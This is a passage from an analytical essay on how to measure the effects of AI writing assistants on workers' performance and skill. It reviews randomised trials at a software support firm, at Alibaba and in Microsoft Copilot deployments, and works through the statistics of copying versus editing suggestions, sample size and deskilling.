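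- Access makes agents follow more suggestions, and makes nobody follow fewer.
- Access affects results only through the suggestions that agents follow.
- One agent's access doesn't affect another agent's results.

The second assumption is easy to meet when agents without access can't see any suggestions, but the logged use rate can still be wrong if they find AI elsewhere. In the experiment described in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), the researchers told everyone not to consult outside sources, but still suspected about 13% of the people without the assistant of using AI, based on traces such as emojis or sudden jumps in word count. If agents without access in the earlier example secretly followed outside AI in 5% of chats, the true difference in use would be 0.15, and the effect of use would be 0.27 instead of 0.20.

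The third assumption, which economists call the exclusion restriction, is the hardest to defend for written suggestions. An agent may read the assistant's diagnosis, learn from it, and write her own reply. Suppose half of the 0.04 gain from access comes from reading suggestions without following them. Following them then adds only 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10 points per chat, half the ratio estimate. If unused suggestions instead distract agents and lower the average score by 0.02 points, following must have raised it by 0.06 to produce the net gain of 0.04, so the effect of following is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30 points per chat.

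Ni and colleagues argue that a direct effect of access is unlikely because suggestions appeared in a separate box and left the rest of the screen unchanged. They also looked at agents who had the assistant but never followed it, and found no significant effect of access on the main outcomes. This evidence is useful, but these agents may have ignored the box altogether, whereas agents who follow some suggestions probably read others that they reject. Researchers also cannot tell which agents without access would never have followed the assistant, so randomisation no longer fully protects this comparison from bias.

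Errors matter more when few people follow the suggestions. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) describes a trial in which random assignment raised compliance with a system's recommendations by 0.89. Dividing the effect of assignment by 0.89 makes that effect, and any error in it, only 12% larger, whereas dividing by 0.20 would make both five times as large.

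### Why access alone can't separate copying from editing

Suppose agents with access copy the suggestion in 20% of chats and edit it in 5%, and access raises ratings by 0.03. If c is the effect of copying and e the effect of editing, then

0.20 × c + 0.05 × e = 0.03

This is one equation with two unknowns, so many answers fit.

| Effect of copying | Effect of editing | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|
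| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 |
| 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 |

In the first row, editing helps twice as much as copying, so the firm should encourage it, but in the second row editing does harm. A larger experiment would measure the 0.03 more precisely but wouldn't show which row is right. Calculating a separate ratio for each kind of use would be wrong, because each ratio assumes that the other kind has no effect. Those ratios would be 0.03 / 0.20 = 0.15 for copying and 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.60 for editing. The experiment does support a combined estimate of 0.03 / 0.25 = 0.12 for following a suggestion in either way.

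Angrist, Santos and Tecchio (2025) show in *One Instrument, Many Treatments* that a single random assignment can separate several effects if researchers add an assumption. Here, researchers would assume that without the assistant, the chats in which agents copied suggestions would have had the same average rating as the chats in which they edited them.

Suppose the average rating is 3.50 without access to the assistant. With access, it is 3.40 in the 75% of chats where agents follow no suggestions, 3.90 where they copy and 4.00 where they edit, for an overall average of 3.53. If the 75% would have averaged 3.40 without the assistant too, the other 25% would have averaged 3.80, because 0.75 × 3.40 + 0.25 × 3.80 = 3.50. If we also assume that chats where agents copy and chats where they edit would both have averaged 3.80 without the assistant, copying adds 0.10 and editing adds 0.20.

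But agents don't choose at random which drafts to edit. They might edit mainly when they have time to spare, and customers might rate those chats well anyway. If the edited chats would have averaged 4.20 without the assistant and the copied ones 3.70, the same data would mean that copying adds 0.20 and editing takes away 0.20.

### Adding a second lever

A better solution is to randomise something else that changes how agents use the suggestions. For example, the firm could remove the one-click send button for a random half of the agents who have the assistant. Suppose that without the button they copy in 10% of chats and edit in 10%. The two rows of the earlier table now predict different results:

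| Effect of copying | Effect of editing | Effect of access with the button | Effect of access without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 |
| 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.02 − 0.02 = 0 |

The firm learns something new from removing the button only if this changes the mix of copying and editing. If removing it halved both, every row would predict the same effect, 0.015.

The calculation also assumes that copying has the same average effect in the chats that each lever changes, and that the same is true of editing. That may be false, since agents who stop copying when the button disappears may be the ones who cared least about the wording. *2SLS with Multiple Treatments* (2022) sets out weaker conditions for separating effects that vary between people. One is "no cross effects", roughly meaning that a lever for one kind of use shouldn't also move people into or out of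 the other. Removing a button could easily break this condition by leading agents to edit suggestions they would otherwise have copied.

Something that changes how often people follow suggestions may also affect their work directly. In *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), a study of people learning to code with a language model, the laboratory's computers turned out to block copying and pasting. Several participants retyped their task or the model's solution and made mistakes. Blocking pasting can therefore cause errors unrelated to whether people edit the suggestions.

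Other studies have changed how people decide, or what kind of help they get. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), 65 students had to justify in writing whether they accepted or rejected each of eight AI suggestions, while another 65 decided without giving reasons. The requirement is meant to reduce uncritical acceptance, but writing a justification might also improve a student's text directly. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and Chan in which experts and non-experts wrote advertisements alone, with a language model that drafted the text, or with one that commented on their own draft. Experts did worse with the drafting model than with no AI, while non-experts improved with the commenting one. This is good evidence that the form of help matters, but it doesn't show whether the experts did worse because they copied.

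A support firm could directly test the assumption most likely to fail by adding a read-only version of the assistant, in which agents can see the draft but can't send or paste it. Comparing these agents with agents who have no assistant would show the effect of reading drafts, apart from the few drafts that agents retype.

When a firm can't randomise, it may still change its rules in some places before others. *When Less Is More* (2026) studies a firm that set employees a target of 200 queries to an AI assistant, then lowered it to 100 in some branches at different times. The researchers compare branches before and after the switch, assuming the branches would otherwise have followed similar trends. Targets change how much people use AI, but making a query isn't the same as following a suggestion, and employees can meet a target with queries they don't need.

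### An experiment that assigned a way of working

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt by Microsoft to vary how people use AI while keeping access the same. At an in-house training day, 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. worked in 194 pairs, all with Microsoft's assistant Copilot. Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs could use Copilot however they liked. The others had to meet by video, talk the plan through, and have Copilot write the first draft from a transcript of the conversation.

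Pairs with the set procedure scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, compared with 15.6 for the rest. Of the 97 pairs with the procedure, 26 handed in nothing, compared with 4 of the 97 without it. Even on the most favourable assumption about the missing plans, the procedure lowered scores by 3.3 points.

This is weaker evidence against the procedure than it looks, because every pair with free use worked in the morning and every pair with the procedure worked in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues calculate that tiredness would have to be about three times as harmful as the largest time-of-day effects in earlier research to explain the gap. They can't rule out other differences between the sessions, such as slower computer systems, and some pairs had trouble connecting. A language model graded the plans, and its tendency to favour long ones explains about a third of the gap.

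Many pairs never followed the procedure. Of the 62 that handed in a plan and described what they had done, 22 met and used Copilot together, 17 met but used it separately, and 23 couldn't meet at all. Pairs that couldn't meet scored 12.3, almost the same as the 12.5 for pairs that followed the procedure fully, while pairs with free use scored 17.2. Being assigned the procedure apparently hurt people who never carried it out, perhaps because they lost time trying to connect. The exclusion restriction therefore fails, and the experiment can estimate only the effect of telling people to work this way. Applying the ratio, which divides the 5-point loss by the 35% who complied, would give −14 points on a 22-point scale, but this isn't a valid estimate of the effect of following the procedure.

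The experiment also didn't record how much of Copilot's draft each pair kept, so it can't separate copying from editing.

### How many workers an experiment needs

A support firm can collect thousands of chats in a week, but chats by the same agent resemble each other. If a few strong agents happen to land in the group with the assistant, all their chats will make it look good. When a firm randomises by worker, and each worker supplies m of the N chats, the number of independent chats that would carry the same information is

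effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the within-worker correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between workers. With 200 chats per worker and a ρ of 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 199 × 0.2 = 40.8, so 20,000 chats are worth about 490.

| Workers | Chats per worker | Total chats | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 490 |
| 100 | 400 | 40,000 | 495 |
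| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 962 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 4,167 |

Doubling the number of workers nearly doubles the information, even if the total number of chats stays the same, while doubling the length of the experiment adds almost none. If agents solve about half of their customers' problems, the 95% margin of error on the effect of access would be about 9 percentage points with 490 independent chats. An analyst who treated all 20,000 chats as independent would report a margin of 1.4 points.

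Correlation within groups reduces the effective sample size only slightly when each group is small. Farach and colleagues had 210 individual documents from 155 pairs, with a correlation of 0.14 within pairs, which left an effective sample of 200. By contrast, *When Less Is More* has sales figures for employees in only eight branches. The firm changed its target by branch, so adding employees in those branches would help much less than adding branches.

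Researchers can recover some precision by comparing each worker with her own results before the experiment, as Ni and colleagues did. They can also hide drafts in randomly chosen chats, so that differences between workers cancel out. If drafts help every worker equally and the correlation is 0.2, the 20,000 chats would then give about as much precision as 25,000 independent ones. But a worker may learn a phrase from the draft in one chat and use it in the next, where the draft is hidden.

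#### Comparing skill groups

To measure the difference in the effect of access between skilled and novice workers as precisely as the overall effect, a firm needs about four times as many workers. Each group contains only half the workers, and the uncertainty in both groups' estimates carries over into the difference between them.

The effect of use is even harder to compare, because the groups follow suggestions at different rates. Suppose access raises ratings by 0.04 in both groups, with a margin of error of 0.02, and novices follow suggestions in 40% of chats and skilled workers in 10%. Dividing by these rates gives an estimated effect of use of 0.10 ± 0.05 for novices and 0.40 ± 0.20 for skilled workers. The estimate for skilled workers may be four times as large simply because they follow only the best tenth of suggestions.

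A failure of the exclusion restriction is also more serious for skilled workers. Suppose the suggestions they follow have no effect, but the suggestion box distracts them and lowers their ratings by 0.02. Dividing by their use rate gives −0.02 / 0.10 = −0.20, which looks like strong evidence that following suggestions harms experts. The same distraction among novices would give −0.05, because their use rate is higher. A study that finds harm from use among skilled workers therefore needs separate evidence that the suggestions they followed caused it. It should also report the effect of access and the use rate for each group, so that readers can see how much of a difference between groups comes from dividing by different use rates.

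### A large trial that recorded no text

Microsoft ran a much larger trial at 66 firms, randomising which of 7,137 office workers got access to Copilot in email, meetings and documents. For up to six months, Microsoft's software recorded when they used Copilot and how they spent their time in its programs. To protect privacy, the researchers did not see what anyone wrote.

Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email (95% confidence interval roughly 0.9 to 1.7), from an average of 11.7. They replied to about as many email conversations as before. Because access was assigned at random and the sample was large, this is strong evidence that offering Copilot saved time on email.

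The effect of use is less certain because it depends on who counts as a user. One analysis counted only regular users, with a 50% cut-off, and estimated that they saved 3.6 hours a week. Dividing 1.3 by 3.6 implies that access turned about 36% of workers into regular users. Another analysis, of the second half of the trial, counted the 80% of workers with access who used Copilot and estimated a saving of two hours.

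The different periods may explain some of this gap, but the cut-off probably explains more. If a worker used Copilot occasionally and saved half an hour, her saving is part of the effect of access, but the first analysis counts her as a non-user and attributes her saving to the regular users. Angrist and colleagues warn that reducing different amounts of use to a yes or no can break the exclusion restriction in this way.

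The trial also can't show how Copilot saved time. Workers may have sent its drafts unchanged, edited them, or read its summaries instead of opening emails. Workers with access opened about seven fewer emails a week, which gives the last explanation some support. But reading a summary doesn't involve following a draft. Without the text, nobody can tell whether the replies got better or worse, or whether anyone over-relied on Copilot. The trial can't show whether skilled and novice workers responded differently either, because although some firms supplied job titles or departments, they covered too few people to compare groups.

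## Comparing skilled and novice workers in customer support

Unlike Microsoft's trial, two large studies of customer support have a record of how good each worker was before the assistant was introduced. In both, the assistant helped weaker agents most, and the quality of the strongest agents' work fell. Neither study shows how often each skill group copied suggestions and how often it edited them, so the drop in quality is hard to explain.

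### Technical support at an American software firm

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied customer support agents who answer questions from small American businesses about payroll, taxes and account access. Most of the agents work in the Philippines, and a typical chat lasts 40 minutes. Their employer introduced the AI assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021.

The firm assigned access at random only in a small pilot. Otherwise, managers booked agents into a three-hour training session when places came up, and each agent got the assistant afterwards. The researchers compared the change in agents' results once they had the assistant with the change among agents who didn't yet have it or never got it. Their data cover 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 got access.

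In the version published in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that access to the AI assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%. Agents solved about two problems per hour before they had the assistant. The 2024 working paper gives the gains for separate groups.

| Skill beforehand | Extra problems solved per hour | Time in the job | Extra problems solved per hour |
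|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.53 | Under 1 month | 0.71 |
| Second fifth | 0.32 | 1–2 months | 0.39 |
| Third fifth | 0.30 | 3–6 months | 0.36 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.26 | 7–12 months | 0.34 |
| Top fifth | 0.02 | Over 12 months | 0.03 |

The estimate for the top fifth has a margin of error of about 0.13, so these agents may have become slightly faster or slightly slower. Their share of problems solved and their customer satisfaction both fell by small but statistically significant amounts. Agents with more than a year in the job had similar declines.

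Some of the decline may have occurred because top-ranked agents had been lucky when they were ranked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents on only three months of results, including problems solved and customer satisfaction. They didn't assign skill groups to agents who never got access, so they didn't compare top agents who had the assistant with equally good agents who didn't. They checked for the effect of luck by plotting problems solved per hour, which kept rising among the best third of agents. The plot is reassuring about overall output but is weaker evidence about quality, where the losses appeared.

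### How adherence changed over time

On average, agents followed 38% of suggestions (the paper also gives the figure as 35%). The middle half of agents' monthly rates lay between 23% and 50%. A suggestion counts as followed if the agent copied it or typed something highly similar.

Agents with more than a year in the job initially followed 30% of suggestions, compared with 37% for those with less than three months. Both rates rose, but the experienced agents' rate rose faster, and after five months the two were about the same. Agents of different skill levels followed suggestions at similar rates from the beginning, and the rate rose in every skill group.

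The third of agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month changed most, going from under 20% to just over half by the fifth month, according to the text. The third who followed the most at the start stayed at just over 50% throughout. The text also describes the lowest third's increase as "over 50%", but a 50% rise would have taken them only to about 30%.

Agents followed the AI's suggestions more often over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say this may be because agents came to value the suggestions, but they also raise the possibility of over-reliance, because top agents increased their adherence as fast as everyone else while gaining little speed and losing some quality. The increase fits both explanations, since agents will follow more suggestions if they learn to recognise good ones or if they stop reading them carefully.

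Agents who followed more suggestions in their first month also gained more from access.

| Share of suggestions followed in the first month | Extra problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.21 |
| Second fifth | 0.23 |
| Third fifth | 0.29 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.31 |
| Highest fifth | 0.43 |

Following more suggestions may have caused the larger gains, but the researchers caution that agents chose how many to follow. Newcomers, for example, followed more suggestions at the start and also gained more from access, so inexperience may explain part of the pattern. Even the agents who followed the fewest suggestions solved more problems with access. They may have followed more later, or they may have learned from suggestions they read but didn't send. The firm's records of software outages help to test whether agents learned this way.

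These five groups mix skilled and unskilled agents, so they don't show whether quality fell more among top agents who followed many suggestions than among those who followed few. That comparison would be much better evidence about over-reliance.

### What an adherence rate of 38% leaves open

In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues write that adherence in this study was "similar across skill levels", but also that the study doesn't "analyze adherence behavior by skill group". The second statement is wrong if it means that the study never compares the groups, because an appendix figure shows adherence by skill month by month and the main text describes the result. It would be fair if it meant that nobody examined how following suggestions affected each group's performance.

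The review's other criticism, that the study doesn't separate copied suggestions from modified ones, is correct and more important. Each group's adherence rate A is the sum of a verbatim rate V and a modified rate M. If a study reports only A, then V could be anything from 0 to A. For skilled workers (S) and novices (N), the difference in verbatim rates must satisfy

−A_N ≤ V_S − V_N ≤ A_S

If both groups follow 38% of suggestions, their verbatim rates could differ by up to 38 percentage points in either direction.

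| | Skilled: verbatim | Skilled: modified | Novices: verbatim | Novices: modified | Difference in verbatim use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only novices copy | 0% | 38% | 38% | 0% | −38 points |
| Both copy half of what they follow | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% | 0 points |
| Only skilled agents copy | 38% | 0% | 0% | 38% | +38 points |

The published rate is consistent with every row, but the remedy would differ from row to row. If skilled agents edit every suggestion, they may be losing quality by trying to repair drafts they should discard. If they copy every suggestion, they may have stopped writing the better replies they used to write.

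Hand-labelling a small sample of replies would narrow this range, but running a larger study with the same measure would not. If the sample showed that each group copies between 60% and 90% of the suggestions it follows, each group's verbatim rate would be between 23% and 34%, and the groups could differ by at most 11 points.

Skilled agents and novices have similar recorded rates of following suggestions, but their true rates may differ. The firm's rule also counts coincidental matches, where an agent independently writes something close to the suggestion, and these are more likely for top agents. If such matches are common, skilled agents follow suggestions less often than novices do.

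### Alibaba's randomised trial

The trial by Ni and colleagues avoids some of these problems. Alibaba assigned access at random among the 5,940 agents in the trial and logged unmodified and edited suggestions separately. The chats averaged under eight minutes, much shorter than at the American firm, and mostly concerned refunds. The assistant offered its diagnosis and proposed solution only in the opening stage.

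In their chats, agents with access to AI suggestions sent one unmodified 17.1% of the time and edited one 4.4% of the time. Averaged over agents' working days, the figures are 21.9% and 7.0%. By either calculation, agents copied more than three-quarters of the suggestions they used.

The next table divides agents into fifths by their customer ratings before the trial. It shows the effects of having access to the AI, whether or not an agent used it. An asterisk marks effects that are significant at the 5% level.

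| Ratings beforehand | Chats in which agents used a suggestion | Change in average rating (scale of 1 to 5) | Change in dissatisfied customers (points) | Change in customers returning with the same issue within three days (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | +0.81* | −21.5* | 0.0 |
| Second fifth | 25.3% | +0.19* | −5.1* | −0.1 |
| Third fifth | 21.9% | +0.08* | −2.1* | −0.2 |
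| Fourth fifth | 18.0% | −0.02 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Top fifth | 18.3% | −0.28* | +7.0* | +0.9* |

The lowest-rated agents used suggestions about twice as often as the highest-rated agents and gained the most. The top fifth of agents declined on all three measures of quality, although they identified customers' issues about 4% faster.

However, Ni and colleagues combine verbatim and modified use whenever they compare skill groups. One of their graphs shows the two separately for each day of the trial, but not for each fifth of agents. The verbatim rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 18.3% for the top fifth and 0 to 39.3% for the lowest fifth. Top agents might copy suggestions up to 39 percentage points less often than the lowest-rated agents, or up to 18 points more often.

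The overall split between copied and edited suggestions is little help in working out what the top fifth of agents did. They used suggestions in 18.3% of their chats. If they handled a fifth of all chats in the trial, the chats where they used suggestions would make up about 3.7 of every 100. Agents as a whole edited suggestions in 4.4 of every 100 chats, so the top fifth could have edited every suggestion they used, or copied every one, without contradicting the published totals. Alibaba already has the data to show how often they did each.

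### Why adherence differs by skill in only one study

Skilled and unskilled agents followed suggestions about equally often at the American firm, but not at Alibaba. This may be partly because the rule used at the American firm counts suggestions that agents retype, while Alibaba's log does not record them.

Suppose top agents at both firms click on or paste 20% of suggestions and type something very similar to another 18%. Their adherence rate would be 38% under the American firm's rule, which counts both, and 20% under Alibaba's, which counts only clicks and pastes. If novices at both firms click on or paste 38% and retype none, the American firm would report no difference between top agents and novices, while Alibaba would report a gap of 18 percentage points, even though agents behave the same way at both firms.

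The length of each study may also matter. The experienced American workers started with lower adherence than new workers and took five months to catch up. Alibaba's trial ended after four weeks, so a gap between its skill groups might have closed later.

### Four explanations for the top agents' losses

Ni and colleagues consider four reasons why the assistant might harm the best agents. Each one predicts something different in the log.

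| Explanation | Prediction for the top fifth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance on poor suggestions | They use suggestions often, or don't distinguish good ones from bad | They use about half as many as the lowest fifth, and are about as selective |
| Harder cases, or worse suggestions | Their customers have different problems, or the AI misdiagnoses them more often | The mix of problems is similar, and the AI's diagnosis matches the agent's about as often |
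| Slow checking | They take longer to decide on a suggestion and reply more slowly at the start | They decide about as quickly as the lowest fifth, and are no slower at the start |
| Disrupted workflow | They spend longer in other chats, reply more slowly later on, and more customers come straight back | All three happen |

To check whether top agents received harder cases, the researchers compared the categories of customers' problems. Refunds made up about 77% of chats in every fifth of agents, both before and during the trial. But the categories are broad, since a simple refund and a bitter dispute with a seller both count as refunds. Even so, harder cases could explain the result only if the assistant also gave worse suggestions for them, because top agents without the assistant would have received them too. The assistant's diagnosis matched the category the agent recorded at the end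 of the chat 0.6 percentage points less often for the top fifth than for the lowest, a difference that could be due to chance.

Top agents do not appear to have spent longer checking suggestions. The top fifth took an average of 6.4 seconds to use or reject a suggestion and the lowest fifth took 7.7, a difference that almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the day and for other conditions that changed over time. These timings may not be typical, because they cover 73,659 chats, about 14% of the number in the comparison of adherence. Reply times are better evidence, because stopping to check suggestions should have slowed top agents' replies in the opening stage, when the suggestions appeared, but their replies were no slower.

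In Alibaba's survey of agents five months after the trial, 62% of the highest-ranked agreed that the suggestions were helpful, compared with 71% of the lowest-ranked. Ni and colleagues take this as a sign that top agents are more sceptical. But 19% of respondents reported more than two years in the job, which is impossible for anyone who had been there less than a year when the trial began, so either the survey reached other agents or some respondents counted earlier jobs. Two-thirds also said they tended to follow suggestions when they were busy, but according to the trial log, agents used slightly fewer when they had more chats open.

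The researchers measured workflow disruption using the order of an agent's messages. An agent who writes to one customer and then to another counts as away from the first chat until she writes in it again. They estimate that going from no use of suggestions to full use would increase the top fifth's time away by 24%, although significant only at the 10% level. Their replies would be 9% slower overall and 17% slower in the closing stage. The share of their customers returning within ten minutes would rise by 3.5 percentage points, with no clear change in later returns. In the other four groups, time away fell or showed no clear change.

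Ni and colleagues conclude that the assistant disrupted top agents' routine for handling several customers at once. They describe the evidence as suggestive because agents chose when to switch chats.

### Whether low use rules out over-reliance

The first argument against over-reliance, that top agents used few suggestions, does not rule it out, because those few could still be the bad ones. Suppose 20% of suggestions are worse than what a top agent would have written. If she uses 18.3% of all suggestions, all from that bad 20%, she uses 92% of the bad suggestions (18.3/20), which is her over-reliance rate. A low-rated agent who uses 39.3% of all suggestions but picks only good ones has an over-reliance rate of zero.

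Selectivity is a more relevant comparison. Top agents used 19.7% of the suggestions whose diagnosis matched the category they later recorded, and 15.5% of the others. The lowest fifth used 40.4% and 37.0%. The gaps of 4.2 and 3.4 points are similar, so Ni and colleagues are right that top agents were no less selective than others. But neither group was very selective. On this measure, all of Alibaba's agents look more like Eli in the earlier example, who had a gap of zero, than like Dana, who had a gap of 50 points.

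The measure itself may be the problem, because it uses the agent's own record as the standard of correctness. Suppose a customer wants an exchange but the AI diagnoses a refund request. If the agent notices, she records "exchange", and the test correctly counts the suggestion as inconsistent. If she goes along with the AI, she may process a refund and record "refund", and the test then counts the mistake as a correct suggestion that she rightly followed. The test therefore tends to miss cases in which an agent relied too much on a wrong diagnosis. A matching category also doesn't show that the proposed solution was right or the wording good. Blind graders who could see the order and the whole chat would provide a better standard.

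#### The size of the loss

A simple calculation gives better support to the researchers' doubts about over-reliance. Let x be the share of suggestions shown to top agents in which the diagnosis matched. Their overall rate of use must be a weighted average of the two rates above:

19.7x + 15.5(1 − x) = 18.3

This gives x = 2/3, so about a third of the suggestions didn't match, and top agents used a mismatched one in roughly 5% of their chats. Access lowered their average rating by 0.28 points. If all the harm fell in that 5% of chats, ratings there would have to drop by more than five points, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. If the harm was spread over every chat in which they used a suggestion, each rating would still have to drop by about 1.5 points. Two lines of text at the start of a chat are unlikely to have done that much damage.

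Workflow disruption also seems too small to explain 0.28 points, unless the delays were concentrated in a few chats that went badly wrong. The increases of 24% in time away from the chat and 9% in time the customer waits for replies are for an agent who goes from using no suggestions to using one in every chat. Top agents used one in 18.3% of chats, which implies increases of about 4% and 1.6%. The average agent spent 181 seconds of a chat away from it and kept the customer waiting for a total of 171 seconds, so access would have added about eight seconds away and three seconds of waiting.

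The estimated effects of full use on ratings are even less realistic, at −1.51 points for the top fifth of agents and +2.14 for the bottom fifth. If they were right, full use would lower the best agents' average rating from 4.0 to 2.5 and raise the weakest agents' from 2.2 to 4.3, putting the weakest well ahead of the best. All five groups used suggestions in fewer than 40% of their chats, and the effect in those chats is a poor guide to the effect in the rest, as explained earlier.

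#### Luck in the ratings

The assistant may also have done less harm than the 0.28 points suggest. Before the trial, the average agent had only about 37 customer ratings, and individual ratings varied so much that an average of 37 has a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way. The gap between the top fifth, who averaged 4.01, and the next fifth, who averaged 3.64, was smaller than that. Many agents must therefore have reached the top fifth partly by luck, and their ratings would have fallen the following month even without the assistant.

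Random assignment solves this problem if researchers compare top agents who had the assistant with top agents who didn't, since both groups would slip back equally. Ni and colleagues say they make this comparison. Their published regressions include terms for each agent, each day and access in each fifth, but none for how each fifth's ratings would have changed without access. If the regressions really leave this out, they count top agents' ordinary slipping back as harm from the assistant and the lowest-rated agents' ordinary recovery as a benefit.

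The published averages for each fifth of agents, before and during the trial, cover only agents with access to the assistant. The top fifth's average fell from 4.01 to 3.85, while the lowest fifth's rose from 2.18 to 2.98. Luck would move both averages towards the middle, though it probably doesn't explain all of the change. The same averages for agents without access would show how much of the change came from the assistant.

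Luck doesn't explain everything. If it did, the share of customers who returned with the same issue should have fallen for the lowest fifth of agents, just as it rose for the top fifth, but the lowest fifth's share didn't change. The top agents' losses may well be real but smaller than reported. If their true loss were 0.05 points, the drop in each chat where they used a suggestion would need to be only about 0.27 points, less than calculated earlier. Over-reliance, disruption or both could plausibly cause a drop of that size.

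#### Top agents with a few months' experience

Alibaba's top fifth are the best-rated of a group of newcomers, who had been in the job for four months on average. The difference between top newcomers and experts may matter less in customer support than elsewhere, because turnover is high and the American firm considers anyone with more than six months in the job "very experienced". Still, the trial doesn't show how the assistant affects agents with years of practice. They might lose more if it interrupts a settled routine, or less if they ignore it.

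Both studies also used assistants much weaker than today's. A top agent who was right to ignore a suggestion in 2020 might be wrong to ignore a current one. If suggestions improve and she follows them as often as before, her over-reliance could fall while her under-reliance rises.

#### Telling copying from disruption

Copying and disruption can also occur together. An agent who sends the opening suggestion with one click can turn to another customer a few seconds sooner. Copying made it easy to leave, but the first customer suffers from the interruption if she stays away too long. The log could show whether agents stay away longer after sending a suggestion unmodified than after editing one. This comparison would be only a first clue, since agents may copy mostly when they are already in a hurry.

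When top agents left a chat, half the time they went to another one in its opening stage, where the assistant offers suggestions. Ni and colleagues treat this as a clue about how agents redirected their attention. But the evidence is inconclusive, because the figure was 60% for the lowest-rated agents, whose ratings improved, and between 49% and 52% for the other three groups.

Alibaba could test these explanations by limiting top agents to one chat at a time on randomly chosen days and switching the assistant off on half of those days. If the assistant does harm by disrupting work across several chats, it should not lower customer satisfaction when agents handle only one chat at a time. If top agents are sending suggestions that are worse than their own replies, customers should still be less satisfied on the days with the assistant.

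## Finding out whether copying builds or erodes skill

Both customer support studies measured agents' results mainly while the assistant was running. A weak agent who sends the assistant's good replies will get better results from the first day, whether or not she learns anything. Her better results therefore don't show that her skill, meaning what she could do without the assistant, has improved.

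*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data are much better at showing people using abilities they already have than at showing them gain new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not on the scale at which people use AI.

At the American support firm, agents who had the assistant from their first day were solving 2.5 problems per hour after two months, while agents who never had it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling this a learning curve, because they can't tell whether agents were learning or just following suggestions. Among agents with the assistant, strong and weak agents' messages also became more alike, with embedding similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61. Weak agents may have learned to write like strong ones, or both groups may have pasted text from the same source.

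### How pasted text can close the gap

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, describes an experiment from early 2023 that shows how much pasting alone can improve the speed and quality of writing. The 453 participants, all professionals, each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. A random half could use ChatGPT for the second task. People in the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used it. Writers with access averaged 4.5 on the second task and took 17 minutes, compared with 3.8 and 27 minutes for the rest.

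The gap between strong and weak writers also narrowed. Each extra point on the first task was associated with 0.41 extra points on the second for writers without ChatGPT, but only 0.14 for those with access.

In the group with access to ChatGPT, 33% reported submitting its first output unedited and 53% reported editing it. These shares total more than the 80% who used ChatGPT, so they are probably percentages of users only. Those who edited were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting, and most for no more than two. Users scored no better than raw ChatGPT output. In an earlier working paper, Noy and Zhang (2023) reported that 68% submitted the output unedited, so the split between unedited and edited use is uncertain. In both versions, people spent little time on the text after pasting it, and spending longer wasn't associated with higher grades.

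Suppose a share s of the writers with access hand in text whose grade has nothing to do with their own skill, and the others write as they did before. The link between the two grades then falls to

(1 − s) × 0.41

which equals 0.14 when s is about two-thirds. Since 80% used ChatGPT, and strong and weak writers were equally likely to use it, pasting could account for the whole change. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this "passive pasting". Noy and Zhang didn't set a third task without ChatGPT, so nobody knows whether the weaker writers had also learned something.

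### Taking the assistant away

To find out whether copying builds or erodes skill, a firm first measures every worker's skill without AI. It then gives the assistant to a random half and logs whether they copy, edit or reject each suggestion. After some months, it has to take the assistant away and measure everyone again. The table shows invented results for the share of problems that new support agents solve.

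| | Before | Some months later | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents given the assistant | 50% | 75% | 56% |
| Agents who never had it | 50% | 57% | 60% |

The effect on skill is the difference between the two groups' changes:

(56 − 50) − (60 − 50) = −4 percentage points

Agents who had the assistant are more skilled than when they started, but less skilled than they would have been without it. A firm with no comparison group would conclude that the assistant had improved their skills.

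"Deskilling" can mean either this kind of missed learning or the loss of a skill someone already had. Missed learning is the main danger for novices, who would otherwise improve. Experts have less left to learn, so harm to them is more likely to show up as a drop below their starting level.

A test given right after AI help is removed can also reflect a loss of effort. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading questions, about half of them with AI help at first. Everyone answered the last three questions alone. The people who had started with AI solved 76% of these, and the others solved 89%. Skipping can't explain the whole gap, because the AI group skipped only 8% and so must have got about 16% wrong, while the others got wrong or skipped 11% in total. The test followed immediately, so it doesn't show whether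 the effect lasts.

*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), an older experiment, found no harm from using a code generator. Beginners who learned programming with one did about as well without it as those who had never used it. A week later they did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. They also had to modify code by hand during their training, which may have given them practice they would have missed by only copying.

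### Why the manner of use should be random

The removal test shows the effect of having the assistant, but not whether copying harms skill or editing improves it, because workers choose how they use suggestions. Curious novices may both edit more and learn faster, even if editing doesn't help them learn.

A firm could instead randomly assign how agents use AI drafts. One group could send drafts with a click. A second would have to type a one-line diagnosis before seeing the draft, and a third would have to write their own reply first. The firm should then compare everyone assigned to each group, including agents who got round the rule, because leaving them out would again let agents' own choices affect who is compared.

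### What happened when the support assistant failed

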